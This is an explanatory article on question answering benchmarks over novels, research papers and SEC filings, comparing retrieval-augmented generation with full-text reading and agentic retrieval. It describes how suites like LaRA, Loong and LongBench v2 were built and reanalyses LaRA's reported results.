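# Question answering benchmarks over novels, academic papers and financial filings as tests of retrieval-augmented generation

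## What the benchmarks ask and which systems they compare

A question answering benchmark over long documents consists of the documents (novels, research papers, company filings), a fixed list of questions about them, and an answer key. Benchmark builders call the answer they count as correct the gold answer, and the passages that support it the gold evidence. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare ways of making a language model answer from documents. The best known is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step selects passages from the documents and the model answers from those passages. The two alternatives are full-text reading, which puts the whole document into the model's input, and agentic retrieval, in which the model issues its own searches, reads the results and decides when to stop.

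A small invented example will do for all three. Calder Pumps and Orrin Valves, two imaginary manufacturers, each publish an annual report for 2024. Calder's report contains this paragraph:

> Revenue rose to $460 million in 2024, from $400 million in 2023. We spent $23 million on research during 2024.

Orrin's report contains a table, headed "in thousands of dollars":

| | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
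| Net sales | 520,000 | 500,000 |
| Research and development | 15,600 | 15,000 |

A benchmark might ask four questions about them.

1. What was Calder's revenue in 2024?
2. Which of the two companies spent more on research in 2024?
3. By what percentage did Orrin's net sales grow from 2023 to 2024?
4. How many people did Calder employ at the end of 2024?

The first answer is $460 million. The second is Calder, with $23 million against Orrin's $15.6 million, though anyone who overlooks the units and compares 23 with 15,600 will pick Orrin. The third is 4 percent, calculated as (520,000 − 500,000) ÷ 500,000. If Calder's report doesn't give a headcount, the correct response to the fourth question is to say so.

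*LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a suite built to compare RAG with full-text reading, has four kinds of question: location, comparison, reasoning and hallucination detection. A location question can be answered from a single sentence or paragraph without further inference, although the question's wording may differ from the text's. A comparison question draws on several parts of the text, and is called a cross-document question when those parts are in different documents. Reasoning questions require arithmetic or deduction, such as working out how two characters in a novel are related. Hallucination detection questions seem answerable from the text but are not.

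Other suites classify questions differently. *UDA* (Hui, Lu and Zhang, 2024) separates counting ("How many regions have revenues of more than $20,000 thousand?") from arithmetic. Loong, the suite of multi-document questions in *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), adds clustering, where the model must sort evidence from many documents into groups, and chains of reasoning that run from one document to the next. Some questions need every document in the collection. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know how many companies took in more net cash from financing than from their operations, a count that one missing report can make wrong.

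### The example in a basic RAG system

A basic RAG system starts by parsing its documents into plain text, before anyone asks a question. Company reports usually come as PDFs, which record where each character sits on the page but often not which table cell it belongs to. Orrin's table may therefore come out as a run of labels followed by a run of numbers. Hui and colleagues show a real table of counts by region in which parsing fused the column headings for North America and Europe into one word. A model can often still work out such a table if the line breaks survive, but otherwise it has to guess which figure belongs to which year.

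The system then splits the text into chunks, pieces of fixed length that it will later search and retrieve as units. Li and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens, with 100 tokens of overlap between neighbors (a token is the unit in which models count text, roughly three quarters of an English word). For the financial test in *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) searched 84 real filings that average about 116,000 tokens each. At that length, the two invented reports would yield about 460 chunks in total. Because the system cuts by token count, the heading "in thousands of dollars" may end up in one chunk and the figures in the next.

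The system then computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and stores these lists as an index. In dense retrieval, the same embedding model converts the question, and the system ranks all the chunks by how close they are to it. Sparse retrieval, of which the formula BM25 is the standard example, scores chunks by the words they share with the question. In their review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that sparse retrieval misses paraphrases but is often safer for proper names and identifiers. A question about Orrin's "revenue" needs dense retrieval because Orrin's table has only "net sales", while sparse retrieval suits the name Orrin. Hybrid retrieval, the setting in LaRA, runs both and merges the rankings.

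The system pastes the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, into the model's input along with the question. Li and colleagues set k to 5, so the model answers from five chunks of 600 tokens. Those 3,000 tokens are a little over 1 percent of the two reports.

One chunk is enough to answer the question about Calder's revenue, though if the index also holds the 2023 report, the retriever may return a nearly identical sentence with other figures instead. For the research question, the five retrieved chunks must include one from each company. For the growth rate, the retriever can supply only the numbers needed to calculate it, since Orrin's report never states the 4 percent figure. For the headcount question, the retriever still returns five chunks, however poorly they match. These might include a passage on pension costs or on layoffs at one plant, and the model has to recognize that they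 don't answer the question. Even a correct refusal is based on about 1 percent of the text, so readers can't tell from the refusal alone whether the report lacks the number or the search missed it.

### The same questions with full-text reading and with an agent

Full-text reading, which many papers call long context (LC), still parses the documents but skips every other step before the answer. The model receives both reports, some 232,000 tokens, along with the question. Ranking cannot leave out a relevant passage, and if the model refuses to answer the headcount question, it does so with the whole text available. But it must find a few lines in nearly three hundred pages.

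The method works only if the documents fit the context window, the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. When Li and colleagues built LaRA, many models had windows of 128,000 tokens, too few for our two reports together. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists models with windows from 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens. It estimates that *The Great Gatsby* takes about 64,000 tokens, *Great Expectations* 245,000 and *War and Peace* 753,000. A benchmark therefore needs a rule for texts that do not fit. ∞Bench, a 2024 suite that includes novels, cuts out the middle of such texts, and Li and colleagues object that this may remove the answer.

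Tang and colleagues count a system as an agent if it chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. In a pipeline, the designer fixes in advance when the system searches, even if it searches in a loop. The agent that Suresh and colleagues built at Microsoft has four tools: "search" queries a whole collection with up to five phrasings at a time, "find" looks for keywords inside one document, "open" reads a window of up to 1,800 lines, and "summarize" lets the agent condense its notes when the conversation approaches 128,000 tokens. After 15 rounds the program forces an answer.

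For the research question, such an agent might search each report for "research", read the lines around each match and the heading above Orrin's table, and convert the units before comparing. For the headcount, it might try "employees", "headcount", "full-time" and "workforce" in turn, then give up. The model has to judge how many empty searches justify the reply "not stated".

Agents search with quite different tools. The "search" tool at Microsoft calls an ordinary company search engine, so basic retrieval remains one tool among several. Belcak and colleagues gave their agent text files and standard command-line tools, with no index. In one recorded run on Loong, the question was which of three papers cite one another. The agent searched two of the papers for the name of the third, found it in a reference list, and then read only the first 1,000 characters of the citing paper to confirm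 its title.

Literal search can miss numbers because of how they are formatted. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes an agent working on a converted PDF in which 14,269 numbers contain digit separators. An agent that searches for 520000 will not find 520,000 unless the search tool normalizes such differences first, as the tool in that paper does. A test result for an "agentic" system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tools it used. The language model can be the same in all three set-ups, and must be if the comparison is to measure only how the text reaches the model.

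### What novels, papers and filings demand

According to the guide *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, 35 percent of the 2,305 questions in NovelQA, a 2024 benchmark on 89 English novels, require combining information from several chapters. Novels also refer to the same character by different names. Harry Potter's enemy is Voldemort in one chapter and the Dark Lord in another, so a search for one name can miss a scene that uses the other. A chunk cut from the middle of a conversation may refer to characters only by pronouns.

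Research papers are short by comparison, around 6,000 words in Hui and colleagues' collection, but dense. For *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), Dasigi, Lo and colleagues had regular readers of such papers mark the evidence for each answer. Among answerable questions with text-only evidence, 55.5 percent needed more than one paragraph. Other answers were in tables or figures. Papers also cite one another, so the answer to a question about a line of work may depend on an entry in a reference list, and reference lists look much the same in every paper.

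Filings are the reports that US public companies must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly the annual 10-K and the quarterly 10-Q. A company reuses its template each year, so the 2023 and 2024 versions of a table have identical row labels and differ only in the numbers, which makes them hard for embeddings to separate. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) points to a further consequence, that a system can find the right filing and still miss the page with the answer. Questions that require calculation add more chances for error. In an example from *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), a user asks for the compound annual growth rate of operating expenses from 2018 to 2020. The system has to find both years' figures, possibly in different tables, and then compute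 (E₂₀₂₀ ÷ E₂₀₁₈)^(1/2) − 1, where E is each year's operating expenses. A figure from the wrong year or in the wrong unit makes the answer wrong, though it can still look reasonable.

### From short texts to whole collections

The earliest of these benchmarks are older than the systems they now test. NarrativeQA (2018) has questions about novels and film scripts, and QASPER (2021) has questions about academic papers. FinQA and TAT-QA (both 2021) use extracts from company reports and supply the relevant page or table with each question, which leaves little to search. Most of these texts are short by present standards. Li and colleagues put the average QASPER paper at 4,912 tokens, and RAG systems commonly pass on 5 to 20 chunks of 300 to 600 tokens, so the retrieved passages could amount to the entire paper. As context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 and beyond, benchmarks began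 to use full-length documents, such as whole SEC filings in FinanceBench (2023) and whole novels in NovelQA. From 2024 on, builders designed benchmarks to compare retrieval with full-text reading, first as one of several aims in UDA and Loong and then as the main purpose of LaRA. More financial benchmarks also appeared in these years. *SECQUE* (2025) has questions written by expert analysts. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (2025) introduced LOFin, which requires systems to search the filings of S&P 500 companies since 2001. *Fin-RATE* (2026) has questions about changes across years and differences across companies. CorpusQA (January 2026) goes up to 10 million tokens, which exceeds the context window of every model its builders tested, so none of them could read the full text at the largest sizes.

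The table lists the main suites and two general ones, LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, that researchers often run beside them. The total for FinanceBench comes from *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026), but most published tests use FinanceBench's public set of 150 questions.

| Suite | Documents | Questions | Typical length | Question kinds | Figures from |
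|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (2018) | Over 1,500 novels and film scripts | 46,765 | About 85,000 tokens | Free-form, written from plot summaries | *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*; Li and colleagues |
| QASPER (2021) | 1,585 papers on language processing | 5,049 | About 4,900 tokens | Extractive, free-form, yes/no, unanswerable | Dasigi and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
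| FinanceBench (2023) | SEC filings | Over 10,000; 150 public | About 116,000 tokens | Finding facts, table analysis, calculation | *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*; Suresh and colleagues |
| NovelQA (2024) | 89 English novels | 2,305 | Often over 200,000 tokens | Detail, single-passage, multi-chapter | *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* |
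| UDA (2024) | 2,965 annual reports, papers and Wikipedia pages | 29,590 | 6,000 words (papers, Wikipedia) to 77,000 (reports) | Extractive, yes/no, free-form, counting, arithmetic | Hui and colleagues |
| Loong (2024) | Financial reports, legal cases, papers; about 11 per question | 1,600 | 10,000 to 250,000 tokens | Locating, comparison, clustering, chain of reasoning | Wang and colleagues |
| LongBench v2 (2024) | Mixed texts, dialogues, code and tables | 503 | 8,000 to about 2 million words | Multiple choice | Belcak and colleagues |
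| LaRA (2025) | Novels, papers, financial statements | 2,326 | Two sets, up to 32,000 and 128,000 tokens | Location, reasoning, comparison, unanswerable | Li and colleagues |
| SECQUE (2025) | 10-K and 10-Q filings | 565 | Extracts supplied with each question | Comparison and trends, ratios, risk factors, analyst insights | *SECQUE*; *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* |
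| LOFin (2025) | SEC filings of S&P 500 companies, 2001 to 2025 | 1,595 | Whole collection to search | Single- and multi-document, partly adapted from older sets | *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* |
| AA-LCR (2025) | Sets of company, government, legal and academic documents | 100 | About 100,000 tokens | Multi-step reasoning across documents | Belcak and colleagues |
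| Fin-RATE (2026) | 2,472 SEC filings from 43 companies | 2,500 per task | 15,311 chunks of about 2,650 words | Includes cross-year and cross-company | *Fin-RATE* |
| CorpusQA (2026) | Financial, education and real-estate documents | 1,316 | Four sets, 128,000 to 10 million tokens | Comparison, ranking, filtering, calculation over all documents | Lu and colleagues |

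## How suites that mix document types are built

Building a question answering suite involves choosing documents, writing questions with gold answers, and checking the result. Writing the questions takes the most work, since a person may need hours to read a 100,000-token document closely enough to ask a good one. LaRA and Loong used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, for most of that work. Hui and colleagues instead reused questions that people had written for older datasets, and Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) paid people to write new ones for *LongBench v2*.

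### Choosing the documents

Li and colleagues chose the text lengths for LaRA first. The benchmark has 887 questions on texts for a 32,000-token context window and 1,439 on texts for a 128,000-token window. They looked for documents just under each limit so that no model would have to truncate them. The smaller set includes short novels and quarterly reports, and the larger set includes full-length novels and annual reports. Most research papers are too short for either set, so Li and colleagues joined several papers that cite one another into one text. The papers and financial reports date from 2024, which made it less likely that models of the time had seen them in training. The novels come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Models had almost certainly seen these, so Li and colleagues replaced the characters' names.

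In the 128,000-token set, the novels, papers and financial reports all average between about 92,700 and 96,500 tokens, so if a system does worse on novels, their length is not the reason. UDA doesn't allow that inference, because its financial reports are more than ten times as long as its papers. *Benchmark dataset for retrieval-augmented generation on long documents* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem in its Chinese and English dataset, where English literary texts average 100,000 tokens and English financial documents 43,000. LaRA's uniform length excludes the longest filings. The real filings in the Microsoft test average almost 120,000 tokens, which is LaRA's upper limit.

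LaRA joins papers into one text, and its questions refer to them by number, as in one that begins "According to paper 2". A model that reads the whole text can count the papers, but a chunk from the middle of a paper doesn't show which paper it belongs to unless the indexing program adds a label. A retrieval system could therefore lose points for a reason that would not arise with separate files.

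Wang and colleagues built the test cases in Loong from 574 financial reports, 629 Chinese court judgments and 764 papers, nearly all from 2024. Each case contains documents of one kind, 11 on average. Some earlier suites made their inputs long by packing irrelevant text around a short passage. In most Loong tasks, every document holds part of the answer, so a system that skips one gets the answer wrong. In the locating task, which makes up 250 of the 1,600 cases, one document has the answer and the others are distractors.

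Hui and colleagues took questions from older datasets and recovered the full documents behind them. Most of those datasets supply only an excerpt, which in TAT-DQA is one to three pages of an annual report. Hui and colleagues looked up each original by title, date and document type, parsed it, and kept it only if its text contained an exact match for the excerpt. They also removed damaged files and withdrawn papers. The resulting suite consists of complete PDF and web files, which a system under test must parse and search itself. Each TAT-DQA question now comes with about 148 pages.

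Bai and colleagues let the question writers supply any papers, textbooks, novels or reports they had read or used. The collection platform rejected files under 8,192 words and files that overlapped heavily with earlier ones. *M-LongDoc* (Chia, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) contains 60 research papers, 60 product manuals and 60 company reports, all from January 2024 or later and 211 pages long on average. Unlike the other suites, it keeps figures and tables as images, so questions can be about charts or diagrams.

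### Writing the questions

For each combination of document type and task in LaRA, people wrote three to five seed questions with answers. GPT-4o was then given these seeds and a set of rules, and it wrote similar questions and answers. In the prompts for financial statements, the answer to a location question must be at most 20 words long and appear in one continuous passage. A reasoning question must be impossible to answer by looking something up. An unanswerable question must use the document's own terms and mention real sections, so that it looks answerable.

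GPT-4o wrote the location and reasoning questions from one segment of text at a time. A program cut the text into segments of about 10,000 tokens, except for the joined papers, which it split at the boundaries between papers. Li and colleagues had found that GPT-4o tended to take its answers from the beginning and end when given a full document. Using segments spread the answers evenly, which also made it possible to measure whether models overlook the middle of a long input.

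For a comparison question, the program drew two segments, and GPT-4o had to write a question that needed both. The evidence for these questions isn't always far apart. In one published example, the task is to state how CISO Global's current assets and current liabilities changed between December 2023 and March 2024. A quarterly balance sheet prints all four figures in one table, so a single chunk may be enough.

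Loong's questions fall into four tasks, shown here with an example of each from financial reports.

| Task | Cases | Example question, in short | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 250 | Basic earnings per share of Dominari Holdings | −$0.91 |
| Comparison | 300 | Company with the highest non-current assets | Harte Hanks |
| Clustering | 641 | Companies grouped by accounts payable (high, medium, low) | Bioethics high, ClearOne medium, Dominari Holdings low |
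| Chain of reasoning | 409 | Trend in Arvana's cash flow from 2022 to 2024 | Up from $3,340 to $139,025, then down to −$120,294 |

Writing such questions from scratch would require keeping eleven reports in mind at once. Wang and colleagues avoided this by compressing the reports first. They listed several hundred key attributes, such as total current assets or shares outstanding, and had GPT-4o extract the value of each from every report, which is a fairly simple task. A program then produced some questions by filling in templates by rule, and GPT-4o wrote others freely from the extracted values, so neither step required going back to the full reports.

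For the two invented companies from the first section, extraction would yield a record with research spending of $23 million for Calder and $15.6 million for Orrin. A template of the form "Which company has the highest X?" then gives a question, and the program takes the gold answer, Calder, from the record. But if GPT-4o overlooks the heading "in thousands of dollars", the record shows $15,600 for Orrin, and the error carries over to every question that uses the figure.

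For court judgments, the builders used the categories from China's official judgments website and a program that separated the facts of each case from the verdict. Some tasks involve matching the verdicts to the facts. For papers, they fetched citation data from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and wrote scripts to find chains in which each paper cites the one before.

To build M-LongDoc, Chia and colleagues had a program pick pages that contain text, a figure or a table. One of several leading models then wrote a demanding question about each page, with the pages before and after as context. The researchers kept only questions that one page can answer, so the suite tests whether a system can find the right page among 200 and explain what is on it, but has no questions that combine distant parts of a document.

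Annotators for LongBench v2 wrote multiple-choice questions, each with four options and the supporting evidence. Bai and colleagues told them to avoid counting questions, simple lookups, trick questions, and questions that need much outside expertise.

People also wrote UDA's questions, but for a different purpose. One question is about the percentage increase in cash dividends from 2015 to 2016, and its gold answer is (0.29 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = 16 percent, evidently calculated from dividends per share. Someone who saw only the table with those figures would use them, but someone with the full annual report could just as reasonably use the total dividends paid and get a different percentage.

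Another inherited problem is that models may already know the answers. Hui and colleagues criticize Natural Questions and similar datasets for relying on Wikipedia, which overlaps with models' training data. Yet one of UDA's six parts comes from Natural Questions and another from a dataset on Wikipedia tables. A model could answer one sample question, about the longest winning streak in mixed martial arts, without any document, and the answer may have changed since. These two parts make up 3,500 of the 29,590 questions, while the financial parts make up 22,893, or 77 percent. An average over all of UDA therefore mostly measures performance on financial reports. Hui and colleagues ran their own tests on a more even sample of 2,503 questions.

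### Checking the questions and answers

Li and colleagues checked LaRA's generated questions in repeated rounds. In each round, people judged a sample of the questions on whether the answers were correct and whether someone would plausibly ask them. If too few passed, Li and colleagues changed the seeds and the prompt and generated a new batch. The choice of seeds mattered most. This process tests whether a prompt works, but it doesn't remove individual bad questions from a batch that passes. Li and colleagues do not report the pass rate at which they stopped.

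Unanswerable questions need particular care because GPT-4o can judge only whether a fact is missing from the text it was given. The paper on LaRA doesn't specify whether that text was a segment or the whole document. If it was a segment, the fact could appear elsewhere in the document, and a system that found it would be marked wrong.

M-LongDoc gives some idea of how many bad questions can be caught by checking every one. The models that wrote the questions also tested them against a checklist, which included whether the question fit the page and could be answered, and 80.1 percent passed. Annotators then checked all of those and rejected 19.1 percent of them, so about 35 percent of the original questions failed one check or the other. The annotators for the academic papers were doctoral students or above in computer science. LaRA's failure rate is probably lower because its questions are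 shorter and have more definite answers, but M-LongDoc's results show that a model's approval of its own questions is not enough.

GPT-4o had to quote the evidence for each answer in Loong, then reread the original text to correct mistakes. People reviewed the results, and the builders kept 1,600 of 2,814 candidates, selecting partly for quality and partly to balance tasks, lengths and languages. Groups of experts in finance, law and academic research, fluent in both Chinese and English, proofread the cases. Wang and colleagues list the expense of proofreading among the suite's limitations, since a proofreader has to search documents averaging 110,000 tokens to confirm one answer. Using a model to write the questions therefore saves much less work in checking than in writing.

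LongBench v2 had the strictest procedure. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) tried each question, and if all three got it right, it went back to its writer as too easy. A human reviewer then tried each remaining question using a search function, and if the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, it also went back. The team dropped questions that needed more than five revisions. In a final sample of 70 questions, the team found 68 fully correct, for an estimated error rate of about 3 percent. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 10 percent.

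An answer key can also be incomplete, and a reviewer who checks only the listed items will miss the gaps. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a later bilingual suite, two annotators independently compare the key with answers from several models and mark any reasonable item that the key lacks as missing. A third person, an expert on long texts, settles disputes and decides whether to change the document, the question or the answer.

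### Uniform questions and local questions

Li and colleagues criticize Loong for having questions that are all alike. They say its clustering questions are only about which papers cite which, and its chain-of-reasoning questions are only about citation chains, so the same question would fit any set of papers. This is too sweeping, because Loong's statistics show that citation questions account for only 270 of the 641 clustering cases and 130 of the 409 chain-of-reasoning cases. The rest concern financial reports and legal judgments.

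The criticism does hold for the papers, though. The 270 and 130 cases make up all 400 of Loong's cases on papers, so none of its questions on papers are about the content of the research. Citation questions also allow a shortcut, because a system can search the reference lists for titles, as the agent in the recorded run on Loong did.

The financial questions are also interchangeable, since "which company has the highest non-current assets?" can be asked of any set of filings. This is less of a defect in finance, because analysts do ask the same question about every company they follow. But a system's score on one attribute probably predicts its score on the next, so 700 financial cases drawn from a common list of attributes provide less information than 700 unrelated questions would.

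Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, a later suite on novels, found that over 75 percent of LaRA's reasoning questions on books in the 128,000-token set start with "why". They also object that questions written from isolated segments are local and simple, and may contain factual errors because the model that wrote them lacked the wider context. One of LaRA's published examples is local and simple in this way. The question is why Richard knew by his second meeting with Karen that she disliked sweets, and the answer is that he had noticed her quietly getting rid of her dessert at the first.

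The count covers only a small part of LaRA. The 128,000-token set has 374 reasoning questions for the three document types combined, 16 percent of the suite, and only a fraction of these are on novels. The objection to segments affects more of the suite, because it applies to every location and reasoning question. The LaRA paper predates this criticism but partly answers it by reporting that questions written from full documents clustered at the beginning and end. Li and colleagues also observed that more varied seeds lead to less uniform questions, which suggests that three to five seeds per task were too few.

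How much local questions distort a comparison is hard to tell from LaRA alone, because it has no human-written questions to compare with. The closest evidence comes from van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, who used two Wikipedia-based datasets and two sets of documents from the software company Pega. For each, they set about 100 questions from people against 100 that GPT-4o had written from single documents, and ranked the same RAG systems on both. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ,

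τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite order. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1.

Four systems that differed only in retrieval settings, such as the number of chunks, ranked in much the same order on the human questions as on GPT-4o's. The average τ was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Agreement was low and sometimes negative for systems that used different language models. Five systems make only ten pairs, so a single reversed pair lowers τ by 0.2, and the researchers did not test for significance. The documents were also short, at most about 4,300 words on average. Still, the systems consistently did worse on the human questions. The top-ranked chunk was usually enough to answer GPT-4o's questions, but on most of the human sets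 a system limited to one chunk did clearly worse than the others.

This is a reason to be wary of LaRA's ranking of models, especially as GPT-4o wrote the questions, marks the answers and is one of the eleven models tested. LaRA also compares RAG with full-text reading, which van Elburg and colleagues did not examine. If model-written questions tend to need only one chunk, they should make RAG look better than questions from users would. LaRA's comparison questions reduce this effect, at least where the two passages really are far apart.

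### What human-written questions cost

Du and colleagues say human annotation is often prohibitively expensive. The pay scale for LongBench v2 allows a rough check. Writers got 100 yuan for each accepted question, 50 more if it was hard, and 20 to 50 more if the document was over 32,000 words. Reviewers got 25 yuan per review. The benchmark has 503 questions, of which 311 are hard, 215 use medium-length documents and 108 use long ones, so the total comes to about 90,000 yuan (some $12,500), or 180 yuan a question. Repeat reviews of rejected drafts would add to this. At the same rate, a suite of LaRA's size would cost about 420,000 yuan, which a company could easily afford but many university groups could not.

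The more serious drawback is the small number of questions per document type. LongBench v2 spreads its questions over 20 kinds of task, which leaves 94 on academic texts, 72 on novels and 37 on financial reports. On the financial questions, a single answer moves the score by 2.7 percentage points. The difficulty filter also removed every question that GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash all answered correctly, so the remaining set is harder for these three models than the original set. How much harder it is for other models is unknown.

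Carefully written questions stay useful for longer. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models, still includes all 503 questions from LongBench v2, along with the 100 from AA-LCR. The researchers ran most of their other tests at fixed lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, adding material to several of them to reach those lengths. They kept LongBench v2 and AA-LCR at their original lengths because stretching the documents would have distorted the tasks.

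## Comparing retrieval with reading the whole text

LaRA, Loong and UDA each compare RAG with full-text reading, using the same language model for both, and their results differ. On LaRA's longer texts, RAG leads by 3.68 points on average. On Loong, RAG trails by 7 to 21 points with GPT-4o. On UDA, RAG leads on financial reports and roughly ties on papers and Wikipedia pages. Much of the disagreement comes from how the tests are set up, including how they treat a text that is too long for the model.

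### Texts that do not fit the window

The texts for ∞Bench's English multiple-choice questions average 184,400 tokens, so the test program cuts about 30 percent from the middle of a typical text to fit a model's 128,000-token window. Li and colleagues point out that two groups used ∞Bench in 2024 to compare RAG with full-text reading and came to opposite conclusions.

To measure how much truncation lowered scores, Li and colleagues retested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They split each over-long text into parts that fit the context window and gave the model each part with the question. The model had to decline if a part did not contain the answer, and a vote among its replies decided the final answer. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 67.7 to 87.9 percent. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 76.0 percent on the truncated texts.

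This does not show that the small model reads better than GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was not tested the same way. The retest also both restored the missing middle of the texts and split them into shorter pieces, which small models handle better. But a 20-point gain for the same model on the same questions is large enough to cast doubt on any ∞Bench score from a model whose context window is smaller than the texts.

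Loong's program adds documents one at a time and skips any that would exceed the model's window. The longest group of cases averages 233,900 tokens, so a model with a 128,000-token window receives little more than half of the material, although most questions need all of it. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's average score fell from 70.4 in the shortest group to 31.1 in the longest, while the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a million-token window, fell only from 63.4 to 50.7. A large window did not guarantee a high score, since GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small model also listed with a million tokens, scored 16.8 in the longest group.

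UDA's rule for reports that exceed the context window is the easiest to overlook. Hui and colleagues gave the model the 30 best-matching segments instead of the full report, so some of the results they list under "long context" are RAG results.

LaRA uses only texts that fit in the context window, which excludes longer documents. Some models now have windows of about a million tokens, enough for nearly any single novel or report. The texts that don't fit are now mostly collections of documents, such as CorpusQA's.

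### LaRA's average gaps

Li and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024, seven open and four proprietary (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model answered every question twice, once from the full text and once from the five chunks that LaRA's hybrid search selected. The table gives the average accuracy with full text minus the average accuracy with RAG, in percentage points, so a positive number means the models did better with full text. The last column is recalculated from the published scores of the ten models other than Mistral-Nemo, which is left out for reasons given below.

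| Question kind | 32,000-token set | 128,000-token set | 128,000-token set, without Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.08 | −5.25 | −0.89 |
| Reasoning | 4.66 | −1.39 | 2.03 |
| Comparison | 15.22 | 14.30 | 18.21 |
| Unanswerable | −10.38 | −22.36 | −20.28 |
| Overall | 2.40 | −3.68 | −0.23 |

Both methods are less accurate on the longer texts, but full-text reading declines more. Its average accuracy drops from 67.5 to 55.5 percent, while RAG's drops from 65.1 to 59.1. A RAG system passes 3,000 tokens to the model in either case, so a longer text makes the search harder but doesn't give the model more to read.

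RAG does worst on comparison questions. Li and colleagues found two causes in the failed cases. Some questions describe one side of the comparison in detail and barely mention the other. A question about Calder's research program that refers to Orrin only as "the other manufacturer" would match several chunks of Calder's report and perhaps none of Orrin's. Other questions are worded so abstractly that no chunk resembles them.

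All eleven models did better with RAG on unanswerable questions in the 128,000-token set. GPT-4o correctly declined 56.3 percent of them with the full text and 67.3 percent with RAG, and GPT-4o-mini declined 32.1 and 59.3 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that a whole document contains more distracting material from which the model can make up an answer. That is plausible, but a system that retrieved nothing useful and always replied "not mentioned" would also get every one of these questions right. Its false refusals would count only as errors on the other three kinds of question, where LaRA's accuracy figures don't separate them from wrong answers.

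The averages also combine models with opposite results. In the 128,000-token set, full text beat RAG by 6.9 points for GPT-4o, 7.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other. The other five models scored 6.5 to 38.1 points higher with RAG. Li and colleagues conclude that weaker models gain more from retrieval, and their data support this.

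### Three checks on the 128,000-token results

The overall figure of −3.68 is a plain mean of the four kinds of question:

(−5.25 − 1.39 + 14.30 − 22.36) ÷ 4 = −3.68

Without the unanswerable questions, the result changes sign:

(−5.25 − 1.39 + 14.30) ÷ 3 = 2.55

Full text leads RAG by about 2.6 points on questions that have an answer. If the three kinds of answerable question keep equal weight, RAG leads overall once more than about 10 percent of questions are unanswerable. LaRA's average gives unanswerable questions a weight of 25 percent. Their share is probably well under 10 percent at a company whose staff mostly ask about things they know to be in the report, but it could be far above 10 percent on a public help page.

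The average gives each kind of question equal weight, so comparison questions count for a quarter of it, though they make up only 198 of the 1,439 questions in this set, or 14 percent. If every question counted the same, RAG would lead by 6.1 points overall but by only 0.2 points on the answerable questions. Neither weighting is wrong, but anyone who quotes the average should know which one it uses.

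A single model accounts for most of RAG's lead. Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, scored 15.2 percent with the full text and 53.3 percent with RAG. With the full text, it got only 23.4 percent of the location questions right, while every other model got at least 60 percent. Without Mistral-Nemo, RAG's lead shrinks from 3.68 points to about 0.2. The median gap across all eleven models is 0.3 points in RAG's favor. Llama-3.3-70B counts twice because Li and colleagues tested both the original and a version with its weights compressed to 8 bits, and both scored higher with RAG. If Mistral-Nemo and the unanswerable questions are both left out, full text leads by about 6.5 points.

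In LaRA, RAG passes five chunks to the model, about 3 percent of a 94,000-token text and about 11 percent of a text in the 32,000-token set. This counts in RAG's favor, because the headline figures compare full-text reading with a very sparing form of retrieval, and a system that passed on more text could do better.

Li and colleagues varied the number of retrieved chunks from 5 to 30 on two models. Qwen-2.5-72B kept improving as the number rose, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved up to a point and then got worse because the additional chunks added more noise than information. Thirty chunks are 18,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the length of the longer texts. The main results therefore probably understate what RAG can do with strong models, and the best number of chunks for one model can be wrong for another.

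They also varied the chunk size from 200 to 2,000 tokens. Very small and very large chunks both lowered accuracy. In the middle range, larger chunks helped a little, but less than additional chunks did. The effects of chunk size and number are hard to separate because, with five chunks, going from 200 to 2,000 tokens per chunk also raises the total from 1,000 tokens to 10,000. A cleaner test would hold the total constant and compare, say, thirty chunks of 300 tokens with fifteen of 600.

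### Eleven documents and five chunks

Unlike LaRA, which marks answers right or wrong, Loong gives partial credit. GPT-4 compares each answer with the gold answer and gives it up to 100 points for accuracy, completeness and the absence of invented content. The average score is the mean over all questions, and the perfect rate is the share of questions that earn all 100 points. A system that misplaces one company when sorting eleven into groups may still get most of the points, but its answer does not count as perfect.

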